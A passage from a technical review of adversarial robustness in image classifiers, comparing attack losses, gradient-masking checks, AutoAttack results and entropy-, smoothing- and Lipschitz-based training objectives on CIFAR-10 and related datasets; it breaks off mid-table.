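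Even an attack with perfect gradients can fail if it maximises the wrong quantity. For a network with K classes, a cross-entropy loss above ln K guarantees an error, because the true class has a probability below 1/K and some other class must have a higher one. A loss below ln 2 guarantees a correct label, because the true class has more than half the probability. Between these values (0.69 and 2.30 for ten classes), the loss alone does not determine whether the label is correct.

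Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, constructed two outputs that an attacker would rank the wrong way round. With ten classes, they can look like this:

| Output | True class | Strongest rival | Other eight classes | Cross-entropy | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly uniform | 0.11 | 0.10 | seven at 0.10, one at 0.09 | 2.21 | Correct |
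| Two-way contest | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.71 | Wrong |

If the ball contains inputs that produce both outputs, an attacker who maximises cross-entropy chooses an input that produces the first and reports that the image is safe, missing the adversarial example that produces the second.

Flattening makes outputs of the first kind more likely. The predicted label changes once p falls below 0.5 if one wrong class has all the remaining probability, but only once p falls below 0.1 if nine wrong classes share it equally. An attacker can raise the cross-entropy of the flat horse output from 0.21 to 2.21 without causing an error.

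An attack on cross-entropy also divides its upward push among the nine other classes. At the flat horse output, it pulls the horse logit down with a strength of 0.189 but pushes each of the others up with a strength of only 0.021. Pixel changes that would raise the "deer" logit may lower the "ship" logit, so the nine pushes can partly cancel out. An attack that targets a single rival class avoids this.

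Robey and colleagues recommend attacking the margin instead. For each wrong class j, the attacker searches the ball for the perturbation that maximises zⱼ − z_true, then keeps the largest result over all j. A positive result means the perturbation causes an error. If the true maximum is zero or less, no perturbation in the ball gives a wrong class a higher logit than the true one. A perfect search for the largest margin violation therefore never misses an adversarial example, whereas a perfect search for the largest cross-entropy can. Real searches are imperfect, so a failed margin attack does not prove that no adversarial example exists.

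Measured robust accuracy depends on which loss the attack maximises. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran the same attack with different losses on 43 networks from published defences. The average robust accuracy was 54.00% when the attack maximised cross-entropy and 49.46% when it maximised the difference of logits used by Carlini and Wagner.

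### Confident networks and the scale of the logits

Croce and Hein also isolated the effect of confidence by dividing all the logits of a published CIFAR-10 network by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000, which changes none of its predictions. With the original logits, almost every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. After rescaling, the same attack gave a much more accurate estimate of the network's robustness. In their main test, a stronger version of PGD left the network with 79.67% accuracy when it maximised cross-entropy, barely below the clean accuracy of 81.30%. Accuracy fell to 41.16% when the attack used a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits.

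They call this scale-free loss the difference of logits ratio (DLR). For a correctly classified image, it is

DLR = −(z₁ − z₂) / (z₁ − z₃)

where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the three highest logits in order. The loss lies between −1 and 0 and reaches 0 when the runner-up catches up with the true class. Multiplying every logit by the same number leaves it unchanged, so a network cannot hide behind large logits.

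The peaked horse output, with top logits of 5, 3 and 2, has a DLR of −2/3. In the flat output, the second and third logits are equal, so the numerator and denominator are the same and the DLR is −1. It stays at −1 if the horse logit falls from 5 to 2 while the others stay level, although that removes most of the margin. The derivative with respect to the true logit is zero whenever the second and third logits are equal. On a perfectly flattened network, the DLR attack therefore starts by separating two rival classes, with no gradient from the true logit. The plain difference of logits always has a nonzero derivative with respect to the true logit, but it depends on scale, so a good test of GCE would need several losses.

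### Imbalanced gradients and label smoothing

The logit margin can mislead an attacker too. It is the difference between the true logit and a rival's, so its gradient combines a direction that lowers the first with one that raises the second. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) found that one of these directions can overwhelm the other and lead the attack the wrong way. The paper illustrates the problem in one dimension. In a similar example with numbers, the input is a single number t, the image is at t = 0, and the attacker may move up to 2 in either direction.

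- The true logit is 2 at the image. It falls by 3 per unit between t = −0.1 and t = 0.5 and is constant outside that range, at 2.3 on the left and 0.5 on the right.
- The rival's logit is −2t everywhere.

At the image, moving right lowers the true logit by 3 per unit and the rival's by 2, so the margin shrinks by 1 per unit and the attack moves right. The margin falls to 1.5 at t = 0.5 and then grows again, so the attack gets stuck there and reports failure. An attack that maximizes only the rival's logit moves left and changes the label at t = −1.15, well within the budget.

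Ma and colleagues used this idea to build an attack called margin decomposition (MD). The first 20 of its 100 steps optimize only one of the two terms, to set a starting point for the remaining steps, which optimize the full margin. The term used first alternates from one restart to the next.

They suspected label smoothing as a cause of the imbalance, because it teaches a network to give all the wrong classes equal logits. In their account, this leaves those logits with small gradients, so the true logit's gradient dominates. To test this, they trained a WideResNet-34-10 on clean CIFAR-10 images with and without heavy smoothing (a parameter of 0.5) and attacked it with perturbations of up to 8 brightness steps:

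| Training | FGSM | PGD | MD |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot labels | 26.41% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Label smoothing | 48.09% | 10.86% | 0.00% |

Label smoothing made the network harder to attack with FGSM and PGD, but it made no difference against the third attack, so the network was no safer.

This label smoothing result is the closest published analogue to the GCE results. Both methods make the probabilities of the wrong classes more equal without using attacks in training, and both raise accuracy a lot under FGSM but only a little under PGD. On CIFAR-10, GCE reached 41.22% under FGSM and 5.91% under PGD, with a different network and a slightly larger perturbation budget. The analogy is not exact, because label smoothing limits the margin and GCE does not. This difference hardly helps GCE, because unlimited confidence adds vanishing gradients to any imbalance caused by equalizing the wrong classes.

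Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) report a more extreme case in *Guidance Through Surrogate*. They trained a ResNet-18 on single-step adversarial examples that started from a large random shift. Without label smoothing, its accuracy under 20-step PGD was zero. Setting the smoothing factor to 0.75, with no other change to the training, raised that accuracy to about 75%. They argue that smoothing flattens the loss only near the training images, which hides the directions in which the network is still vulnerable.

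### Checks for gradient masking

Researchers usually look for gradient masking by running several attacks and checking whether the results are in a sensible order. Most of the standard signs come from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), and the last one in this table comes from Gomes's *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022). Chen and colleagues reported the results for COT and GCE.

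| Sign of masking | Result for COT or GCE |
|---|---|
| An attack without the network's gradients beats a white-box attack | COT: transferred FGSM causes more errors than white-box FGSM on all five networks |
| A single-step attack beats an iterative one | GCE, CIFAR-10 at 0.2: FGSM leaves 11.81%, MIM 12.69% |
| An attack with no size limit does not always succeed | GCE, MNIST: the Carlini-Wagner attack leaves 25.6% |
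| A larger budget does not lower accuracy | GCE, MNIST: MIM leaves 39.81% at 0.2 and 38.78% at 0.3 |
| A single-step attack does far worse than stronger ones | GCE, CIFAR-10 at 0.04: FGSM leaves 41.22%, PGD 5.91% |

The third row is the strongest evidence, because the same attack succeeded on every image with the cross-entropy network. The second is weaker because the difference is less than one point, at a budget where accuracy is close to the 10% expected from guessing. The fourth is also weaker because accuracy does fall, though only slightly.

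The last sign is weak on its own. Gomes measured 43.0% accuracy under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD for an undefended ResNet-18, at a budget of 8 steps, and did not count that network as masked. GCE's best-looking result, 41.22% under FGSM, is therefore about what an undefended network can score. In a clearer case of masking, a network trained on FGSM examples was 71% accurate on clean images and 88.5% accurate on FGSM examples with a budget of 16 steps, but PGD reduced its accuracy to zero even at 8 steps.

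Passing the checks does not prove that a network is robust either. Naseer and colleagues observe that recent defences trained with label smoothing generally pass the older tests but are still much less robust than they look. Feature Scatter is an example in Gomes's results. An attack with no size limit reduced its accuracy to zero, as it should. A black-box attack with a budget of 8 steps was hardly stronger than PGD, with accuracy at 67.0% under the black-box attack and 67.5% under PGD. Yet a stronger combination of attacks reduced accuracy to 39.0%. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a widely used guide, describes its own checklist as "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation.

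### Two related defences

Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen published defences and greatly reduced the accuracy of all of them. Nearly all of the original papers had included an adaptive attack, but it was too weak or aimed at the wrong thing. The thirteen do not include COT or GCE, but they do include two closely related defences by Pang and colleagues, who had earlier proposed reverse cross-entropy.

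The first defence replaces cross-entropy with the Max-Mahalanobis loss, which pulls the hidden features of each class towards a fixed centre. The logits are negative distances to these centres. The centres are equally spaced, so an image whose features sit exactly on its own centre has equal logits for all the wrong classes. Tramèr and colleagues found that the highest logit was usually near 0 and the rest near −200, a gap so wide that cross-entropy gives an attacker almost no gradient to follow. Dividing the logits by a constant lowered accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from 24% to 18%. They then dropped cross-entropy and moved the features directly towards each wrong centre in turn, which lowered accuracy to below 0.5% at a perturbation budget of 0.031.

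The second defence trains several networks together, rewarding high entropy in their combined output and encouraging them to disagree about the classes other than the leading one. The original evaluation used many attacks, but ran BIM, PGD and MIM for only ten steps, each a tenth of the budget. The reported accuracy was 48% at a budget of 0.01. Tramèr and colleagues reduced it to 26% by tripling the step size, and to 10% with 250 steps. They brought it to zero by repeating the attack from new starting points and adding one that approaches the image from the far side of the decision boundary. The original attacks had stopped too early. BIM in the GCE paper also takes ten steps of a tenth of the budget.

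A suitable loss and enough steps were sufficient to break both defences. Tramèr and colleagues advise keeping attacks simple and leaving out additional loss terms unless they are necessary. The FGSM test of COT went against this advice by adding a loss term. The test was adaptive in that it used knowledge of the training objective, but the added term appears to have made it weaker.

### AutoAttack and combined losses

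Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that the quality of a test would depend less on how hard the defenders tried to break their own network. It has no settings to tune and combines four attacks:

1. Auto-PGD on cross-entropy. Auto-PGD starts with large steps, halves the step size when progress stalls, and then resumes from the best point so far.
2. Auto-PGD on a version of the DLR loss that aims at one wrong class at a time, for the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.
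3. FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
4. Square Attack, a random search that changes square patches of the image and uses no gradients.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. This is stricter than reporting the lowest of the four accuracies, because different attacks can succeed on different images.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from published defences that use no randomness. Accuracy fell below the reported figure for 48 of them, and by more than ten percentage points for 13. One network by Pang and colleagues, apparently the Max-Mahalanobis one, shows why it matters that AutoAttack combines different attacks. Its accuracy was 89.48% under Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, 35.82% under Square Attack and 0.00% under the targeted DLR attack. Under the first attack alone, it would have ranked as the most robust CIFAR-10 network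 in the comparison.

AutoAttack became the usual test for defences. By 2022, the public leaderboard RobustBench listed AutoAttack scores for more than 120 defences, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test, not a final one. Tramèr and colleagues go further and argue that no automatic procedure can replace an attack designed for the specific defence.

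Recent work tries to keep attacks just as strong with less computation. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026) use cross-entropy for Auto-PGD's first gradient and the untargeted DLR loss from then on. A refined version adds a few early steps that push each image away from a low-ranked class. The table shows the robust accuracy and running time for two adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 networks, with a perturbation budget of 8 brightness levels.

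| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Seconds | CIFAR-100 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 70.28% | 272 | 44.06% | 213 |
| DLR only | 68.23% | 276 | 39.59% | 216 |
| DLR first, then cross-entropy | 69.55% | 274 | 43.01% | 215 |
| Cross-entropy first, then DLR | 67.67% | 276 | 39.00% | 215 |
| The same, refined | 67.44% | 275 | 38.94% | 215 |
| DLR aimed at each class in turn | 67.29% | 1,938 | 38.81% | 1,241 |

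The refined version comes within 0.15 points of the targeted attack in about a sixth of the time. The order of the losses matters, since starting with DLR and finishing with cross-entropy is weaker than using DLR throughout. These networks are among the more robust ones available, so their gradients are presumably informative, and the results don't measure how well the method works under gradient masking. A first step on cross-entropy could be useful on a flattened network, where the untargeted DLR loss has zero gradient with respect to the true logit, but the paper does not test such a network.

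### The missing independent test

No one appears to have independently re-evaluated COT or GCE, and neither is among the defences that Croce and Hein, Tramèr and colleagues, or Ma and colleagues attacked. This matters little for COT, because its own developers measured an accuracy of zero on CIFAR-10. GCE's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is at most 5.91% for perturbations of about 10 brightness steps, according to a single published PGD attack whose loss function is uncertain. Given what happened to the label-smoothed network under MD, GCE's accuracy under AutoAttack seems most likely to be close to zero. Checking this would require training one ResNet-56 with the released code and running AutoAttack once, with no tuning.

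## Flattening outputs during adversarial training

In ordinary training, a flattening loss acts only at the training images, so the network can still be steep around them. Adversarial training partly fixes this, because the loss can then act at one of the weakest points the attack finds in the ball around each image.

A term that flattens the outputs can supplement cross-entropy, whose value does not depend on how the incorrect classes share their probability. For example, if a model gives "horse" a probability of 0.35 for a perturbed photograph of a horse, the predicted label is wrong when "deer" has 0.40 but right when each of the nine incorrect classes has about 0.07.

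There is also reason to expect flattening to add little during adversarial training, because a flattening term matters most once the network is confident and cross-entropy's gradient has faded. The network is much less confident at perturbed images, so cross-entropy still strongly lowers the logit of the strongest rival class. GCE is also weak at these images. With α = 1/3 and p = 0.35, it raises the true logit less than a quarter as strongly as cross-entropy does.

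### GCE as the outer loss

Chen and colleagues tested this combination by replacing cross-entropy with GCE in the outer minimisation of PGD training. They kept cross-entropy for the attack, arguing that PGD with this loss provably finds the best adversarial examples available to any gradient-based method. Mądry and colleagues had supported this claim with experiments rather than a proof, but the choice was sensible because GCE is a poor loss for an attack to maximise. The table gives accuracy under PGD, with 40 iterations on CIFAR-10 and 100 on MNIST.

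| Dataset and L-infinity budget | Cross-entropy | GCE | Difference, in test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.04 | 41.50% | 41.57% | 7 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.08 | 12.93% | 13.16% | 23 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 83.67% | 83.85% | 18 |

Each test set has 10,000 images. Chen and colleagues call the gain "noticeable", but they report one figure per cell, with no repeated runs. In *Lower Difficulty and Better Robustness*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2022) trained TRADES networks on CIFAR-10 three times at each of seven settings, and the standard deviation of robust accuracy was between 0.15 and 0.40 points. All three differences in the table are small enough to come from the random starting weights.

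GCE raised accuracy under PGD at 0.04 from zero to 5.91% without adversarial training, but by only 0.07 points with it. Chen and colleagues did not report clean accuracy for the adversarially trained networks and attacked them only with PGD on cross-entropy, so GCE might have had effects that this test can't detect.

### Entropy and label smoothing over all classes

Later work mostly added a reward for the entropy of the whole output, which evens out the probabilities of the incorrect classes but also limits the probability of the true class. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2020) compared this entropy bonus with label smoothing, each with and without adversarial training. It used strong settings, with a weight of 2 on the entropy and, on CIFAR-10, a weight of 0.74 on the uniform part of the smoothed label. With either method, the loss on a training image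 is lowest when the true class has a probability of about 0.33 and a logit margin of about 1.5.

The adversarial training gave equal weight to clean images and to images perturbed by up to 8 of the 255 brightness levels. The table shows the percentage accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaged over three trained networks. "Logit difference" is PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss in place of cross-entropy.

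| Attack | Entropy alone | Smoothing alone | Adversarial training | With entropy | With smoothing | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.71 | 95.15 | 86.47 | 87.87 | 88.31 | 84.01 |
| PGD, 10 iterations, 8 levels | 37.49 | 46.12 | 48.87 | 53.89 | 53.22 | 51.35 |
| PGD, 40 iterations, 8 levels | 5.01 | 6.26 | 43.03 | 45.95 | 44.79 | 46.74 |
| Logit difference, 40 iterations, 8 levels | 6.70 | 9.28 | 43.63 | 44.52 | 43.75 | 45.78 |
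| PGD, 40 iterations, 16 levels | 0.70 | 0.93 | 10.26 | 19.56 | 18.30 | 15.27 |
| Logit difference, 40 iterations, 16 levels | 1.16 | 2.35 | 10.66 | 17.79 | 17.09 | 14.47 |

Without adversarial training, most of the apparent robustness is gradient masking. The entropy network's accuracy is 37.49% under the ten-iteration attack but 13.26% under perturbations made for a different network. Jin and colleagues also tried 10,000 random perturbations on images that had survived PGD, which fooled the entropy network on 20 of 368 images and the label-smoothed one on 70 of 487. The same search found no errors in the adversarially trained networks, with or without the entropy bonus.

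The entropy bonus seems to help with adversarial training, though the size of the gain depends on the attack. At a budget of 8 levels, the bonus raises accuracy by 2.9 points under 40-iteration PGD and by 0.9 under the logit-difference attack. The lower of each network's two results is 43.03% without the bonus and 44.52% with it, a gain of 1.5 points. TRADES, which has no entropy term, does better than either network at this budget, but its clean accuracy is nearly four points lower than that of the network trained with the bonus.

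With perturbations of 16 levels, twice the size used in training, the gain is about seven points. The gain is larger for the wider WideResNet-34-10, whose accuracy under the logit-difference attack rises from 18.90% to 31.31%. Jin and colleagues checked for masking by running attacks for up to 256 iterations and by enlarging the perturbations until accuracy reached zero. They also attacked with smoothed labels, tuning the amount of smoothing for each attack. This lowered the scores, but at 16 levels the entropy-trained ResNet-18 still scored about seven points higher than the one trained with plain adversarial training.

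They did not run AutoAttack, and other defences trained with label smoothing have passed similar checks and then lost much of their accuracy under stronger attacks. The cause of the gain is also uncertain. Their objective includes the entropy bonus in the inner maximisation, so the training attack favours confident errors over those that merely have high loss. Some of the gain may come from this change to the attack rather than from flatter outputs.

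### A better quotient without the robustness

Jin and colleagues also measured both parts of the margin-to-Lipschitz quotient, which almost nobody else has done for an entropy-based objective. For 2,000 CIFAR-10 test images, they computed the logit margin and the spectral norm of the Jacobian at each image, then ran an L2 attack with a budget of 0.5. The fourth row below is the margin divided by the spectral norm.

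| | Ordinary | Entropy alone | Adversarial training | With entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average margin | 10.55 | 1.31 | 6.12 | 1.12 |
| Average Jacobian norm | 72.26 | 3.44 | 10.69 | 0.84 |
| Average quotient | 0.19 | 2.81 | 0.64 | 2.99 |
| Average margin ÷ average norm | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.57 | 1.33 |
| Deviation from linearity | 4.4 | 52.5 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| Accuracy under attack | 0.3% | 16.6% | 59.1% | 61.4% |

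Training with entropy alone gives almost as high an average quotient as adversarial training with entropy. If the Jacobian norm at the image were a valid Lipschitz constant, a quotient of 2.81 would guarantee an L2 radius of 2.81/√2 ≈ 2.0. But an attack with a quarter of that radius leaves only one image in six correctly classified.

This is because the Jacobian norm at the image is only a lower bound on the local Lipschitz constant, and here it is a very loose one. The fifth row compares the actual change in the logits, from the image to its adversarial example, with the change predicted by the Jacobian. For the entropy network, the difference between the two is 52 times as large as the predicted change. The network is nearly flat at the image but steep a short distance away, which the loss allows because it acts only at the image.

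The average quotient is also misleading. For entropy alone, it is seven times the ratio of the average margin to the average norm, probably because the Jacobian almost vanishes on a minority of images. The fourth row is less sensitive to those images, and it ranks the four networks in the same order as their accuracy.

Adding entropy to adversarial training shrinks the margin by a factor of about 5 and the Jacobian norm by a factor of about 13, without making the network much less linear. This is the best published evidence that an entropy term can lower the Jacobian norm by more than the margin. But the quotient in the fourth row more than doubles while accuracy rises by only 2.3 points, so most of the improvement in the quotient doesn't make the network more robust.

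### Maximum entropy with TRADES, under AutoAttack

Wu and colleagues put a similar term through AutoAttack. They believed that nobody had yet studied maximum-entropy regularisation in adversarial training, although Jin and colleagues had done so two years earlier. Their version adds the term to TRADES:

L = −ln p(x) + λ KL(P(x)‖P(x′)) − H(P(x))

Here P(x) is the output for the clean image, P(x′) is the output for the perturbed image, p(x) is the probability of the true class, and H is the entropy over all ten classes.

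They argue that the KL term is easier to reduce when entropy is high. Their proof covers two classes, where complement entropy is always zero, so it doesn't address how the incorrect classes share their probability. It also compares two networks that predict the same label at every point of every ball, which makes them equally robust by definition. The theorem therefore shows only that one has a lower loss. Halving all the logits would also lower the loss without changing any predicted label. This may explain why the entropy term works best with a larger λ, which would compensate for the smaller penalty.

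The table gives averages over three runs for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, in percent, with a budget of 8 levels.

| λ | TRADES, clean | TRADES, AutoAttack | With entropy, clean | With entropy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 83.62 | 46.92 | 87.14 | 44.22 |
| 6 | 81.45 | 48.04 | 85.64 | 46.58 |
| 9 | 79.42 | 48.53 | 84.69 | 47.82 |
| 12 | 77.91 | 48.20 | 83.52 | 48.71 |
| 15 | 76.60 | 48.39 | 82.54 | 48.39 |
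| 18 | 75.74 | 47.72 | 81.58 | 48.69 |
| 21 | 75.03 | 47.64 | 81.23 | 49.04 |

The entropy term lowers robust accuracy at λ = 3, 6 and 9. When each method uses its best setting, however, the term raises robust accuracy by 0.51 points, with standard deviations of 0.19 and 0.25 for the two methods. The effect on clean accuracy is larger. At a robust accuracy of roughly 48.6%, the network with the entropy term classifies 83.52% of clean images correctly, compared with 79.42% for plain TRADES.

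Robust accuracy was about the same whether the entropy term was applied to clean images (49.04%) or perturbed ones (48.90%). This isn't surprising in TRADES, whose KL term already pulls the model's outputs on clean and perturbed images together.

The same paper introduces Friendly Adversarial Interpolation Training (FAIT), which has no entropy term. FAIT takes the intermediate image after two of the attack's ten iterations, and penalises the change in output between the clean and intermediate images and between the intermediate and final images. It reached 49.41% accuracy under AutoAttack. Adding the entropy term brought that to 49.49%, with a standard deviation of 0.37, so the term added no measurable robustness to FAIT.

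### A standard-deviation term that does not flatten

Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024), in *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, report larger gains. Their measure looks like a relative of complement entropy, because it describes how the incorrect classes lie relative to the true one:

M = √( Σ (pₖ − p)² / (K − 1) )

The sum is over the incorrect classes, pₖ is the probability of incorrect class k, and p is the probability of the true class. Training maximises M at each perturbed image that the network still classifies correctly. It skips misclassified images, because for them a larger M could mean a lower p.

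For a fixed p, M is smallest when the incorrect classes are equally likely, so maximising it works slightly against flattening. With ten classes and p = 0.4, M is 0.333 if the other nine share the remaining probability equally. If one incorrect class has 0.35 and the other eight share 0.25 equally, M rises to 0.348, although the margin falls from 0.333 to 0.05. Fakorede and colleagues treat evenly spread probabilities as a warning sign, since the network might then confuse the image with any of the other classes.

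The term's main effect is to raise p. At the weight of 3 used in the experiments, and when the incorrect classes are equally likely, it pushes the true logit up 3.3p times as hard as cross-entropy does, or twice as hard at p = 0.6. This ratio grows with p, so the term shifts training effort towards perturbed images that the network already classifies correctly. The gains hold under AutoAttack in all twelve comparisons, each averaged over three runs. The table gives robust accuracy in percent.

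| Network and dataset | Adversarial training | With the term | TRADES | With the term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 47.95 | 49.56 | 48.96 | 50.80 |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 | 51.92 | 53.57 | 53.07 | 54.21 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 43.23 | 45.95 | 43.96 | 46.51 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 24.07 | 26.38 | 24.65 | 26.45 |
| ResNet-18, SVHN (house numbers) | 45.95 | 47.15 | 46.45 | 49.21 |
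| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 17.91 | 20.01 | 16.82 | 19.71 |

The improvements range from 1.1 to 2.9 points, and no standard deviation exceeds 0.15. The gains sometimes look larger under weaker attacks. On SVHN, adding the term to ordinary adversarial training raised accuracy by 5.2 points under a 20-iteration logit-difference attack but by only 1.2 points under AutoAttack.

Fakorede and colleagues also argue that the term is unlikely to mask gradients, because an attack that minimises M works nearly as well as one that maximises cross-entropy. They ran that attack on networks trained without the term, so the result can't show how the term affects a network's gradients. The AutoAttack results are better evidence.

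### How large these gains are

The RobustBench leaderboard accepts results from adaptive attacks as well as AutoAttack scores, because its maintainers want the best known estimate of each network's robustness. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the leaderboard's 98 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks for L-infinity perturbations of 8 levels. Their average robust accuracy is 53.44%. The most robust, a WideResNet-94-16 that uses the MeanSparse method, has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) instead ranks a network by Bartoldson and colleagues first, which has the same architecture.

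The best ResNet-18 with an entropy term reaches 49.49%, about 26 points below the leader. The comparison is unfair because the leading network is far larger. In experiments by Fakorede and colleagues, moving from ResNet-18 to WideResNet-34-10 raised robust accuracy by about four points, more than any of the added terms did on CIFAR-10.

Small changes in testing can also raise scores by half a point. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* reports results on a quarter of the test images and leaves out one of AutoAttack's four attacks, and its scores are about 0.5 points higher than the leaderboard's for the same networks.

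Differences between baselines matter more. For ordinary adversarial training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues report 45.83% accuracy under AutoAttack, while Fakorede and colleagues report 47.95%. Plain TRADES in the later paper reaches 48.96%, within 0.1 points of Wu and colleagues' best result from adding entropy to TRADES, and its clean accuracy of 82.65% is 1.4 points higher. Wu and colleagues trained on batches of 512 images to save time, and Fakorede and colleagues used batches of 128, so a better-tuned baseline might account for the entropy term's whole advantage.

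## Objectives that control the margin and the Lipschitz constant together

COT and GCE can widen the logit margin, but neither has a term that limits how fast the margin shrinks as the input moves away from the image. Some other objectives limit this rate by controlling the slope at the training images or at random points near them. Others use a proven bound that holds everywhere, and only a proven bound gives a certified radius.

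### Penalising the slope at training images

Hein and Andriushchenko proposed the cross-Lipschitz regulariser, which penalises differences between the gradients of the logits:

Ω = 1/(nK²) · Σᵢ Σₗ,ₘ ‖∇zₗ(xᵢ) − ∇zₘ(xᵢ)‖₂²

The outer sum runs over the n training images and the inner sum over all pairs of the K classes. Training minimises cross-entropy plus λΩ. The cross-entropy term raises the margin, and λΩ lowers the rate at which the margin can change. Adding the same function to every logit leaves both terms and all predictions unchanged.

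For one MNIST image of a 1, the smallest perturbation that changed the label had an L2 length of 2.6 with this regulariser, 1.2 with weight decay and 1.1 with dropout. Across MNIST, the regulariser generally improved both the guaranteed radii and the resistance to attack. On CIFAR-10 the guarantees were not significantly better, which Hein and Andriushchenko attribute to the weakness of their one-hidden-layer network on that dataset.

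The regulariser is still not a certificate. The theorem requires the largest gradient difference anywhere in a ball, whereas Ω averages squared differences at the centres of the balls. A network can be flat at every training image but steep a short distance away, like the entropy-trained network that Jin and colleagues measured. Most of the terms in Ω also don't affect the guarantee, since with ten classes only a fifth of the pairs include the true class.

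Hein and Andriushchenko certified each image by computing an upper bound on the gradient differences over the whole ball around it. They derived such bounds only for kernel methods and networks with one hidden layer. In deeper networks, their technique has to treat almost every path separately, so the computation grows rapidly.

### Random samples in place of a bound

A newer objective called MaCS extends the control from the image to random points around it. Khazem (2026), in *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models*, defines it as

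L = cross-entropy + 0.1 · max(0, 1 − margin)² + 0.5 · KL(P(x)‖P(x̃))

Here x̃ is a copy of the image with mild noise and blur. Unlike COT and GCE, the second term stops increasing the logit margin once it reaches 1. The third term penalises differences between the predicted probabilities for the image and for x̃. Khazem motivates the loss with the margin-to-Lipschitz bound but calls this consistency term an "empirical proxy", because small changes at sampled points do not imply a small worst-case Lipschitz constant.

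On CIFAR-100, MaCS raised the average margin of a ConvNeXt-Tiny network from 2.31 to 3.64 and lowered its estimated sensitivity to noise from 4.87 to 3.52, so the ratio of margin to sensitivity rose from 0.47 to 1.03. These measurements need some caution, partly because the same two margins appear, to the second decimal, in the paper's logit statistics for a ResNet-50, so one of the tables may be mislabelled. The sensitivity is the largest change in any logit divided by the length of the noise, which is about 5.5 for a 32 by 32 image. A sensitivity of 4.87 would therefore mean that some logit typically moves by 27, but the largest logit in those statistics averages only 8.7.

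MaCS clearly helps with common image corruptions such as noise, blur and fog. With a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy from 39.92% to 43.48% on corrupted images and from 87.63% to 91.10% on clean ones. The extra forward pass makes training take about twice as long. Khazem ran no adversarial attacks and certified no radius, so "robust" in the title refers to corruptions only.

Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, also sample noise around training images, but penalise the network whenever its features change by more than a chosen constant L times the input change. If the network always stayed within this limit, a classifier that tolerates feature changes of size ε would tolerate input changes of size ε/L. Their best MNIST model kept 52.9% accuracy under PGD with perturbations of up to 0.20, while nearly all the unconstrained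 models failed. They too describe the robustness as empirical, not certified.

### Lipschitz-margin training

A certificate needs an upper bound on the constant, and the bound has to be cheap enough to recompute at every training step. In 2018, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, put such a bound directly into the loss. Their method has three steps:

1. Compute an upper bound L on the Lipschitz constant of the whole logit vector by combining the constants of the layers.
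2. For a chosen L2 radius c, add √2·c·L to every incorrect logit. Softmax depends only on differences, so this is the same as subtracting √2·c·L from the true logit.
3. Apply cross-entropy to the adjusted logits.

The adjustment is the largest amount by which a perturbation of size c could reduce the margin. If the true class still has the highest logit after the adjustment, the image has a certified radius of at least c.

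The peaked horse output has a margin of 2. If L = 4 and c = 0.25, the adjustment is 1.41, which reduces the margin to 0.59 and raises the loss from 0.21 to 0.67. A network with the same logits but L = 8 has a loss of 1.60. Under ordinary cross-entropy, COT or GCE, the loss would be the same for both networks.

Rescaling the logits no longer lowers the loss on every correctly classified image, because it also rescales the adjustment. As the scaling factor grows, the loss goes to zero if the certified radius exceeds c, but grows without limit if the radius is smaller than c.

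However, the method does not reward flattening. The flat and peaked horse outputs have the same adjusted loss of 0.67 because the true class has the same probability in both, even though the certified radius at L = 4 is 0.65 for the flat output and 0.35 for the peaked one. Lipschitz-margin training therefore controls the slope, which flattening does not, but its loss, like cross-entropy, does not depend on how probability is divided among the incorrect classes.

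The extra computation is small. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimate each layer's largest stretching factor with the power method, which applies the layer repeatedly to a vector until the vector lines up with the direction of greatest stretch. They keep the vector between training steps, so one repetition per step is enough, and this takes about as much computation as adding one image to the batch. They also account for batch normalisation, a rescaling layer that could otherwise undo a limit on the weights.

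On a small MNIST network, Lipschitz-margin training raised the median certified L2 radius to 1.02, from 0.012 with ordinary training. The new radius exceeds the median size of the perturbations that fooled the ordinary network, 0.97. Much of the gain came from a tighter bound. The computed Lipschitz constant was about 40 times an estimate of the true global constant for the ordinary network, but only 1.4 times the estimate after Lipschitz-margin training. Training against a loose bound can thus produce a network for which the bound is fairly tight.

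The method was much less successful at certifying a larger network, a 16-layer wide ResNet trained on SVHN, the house-number dataset. The table gives the network's accuracy in percent and the size of the L2 perturbations that the Carlini-Wagner attack found.

| Training | Clean | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 98.31 | 72.38 | 20.98 | 2.02 |
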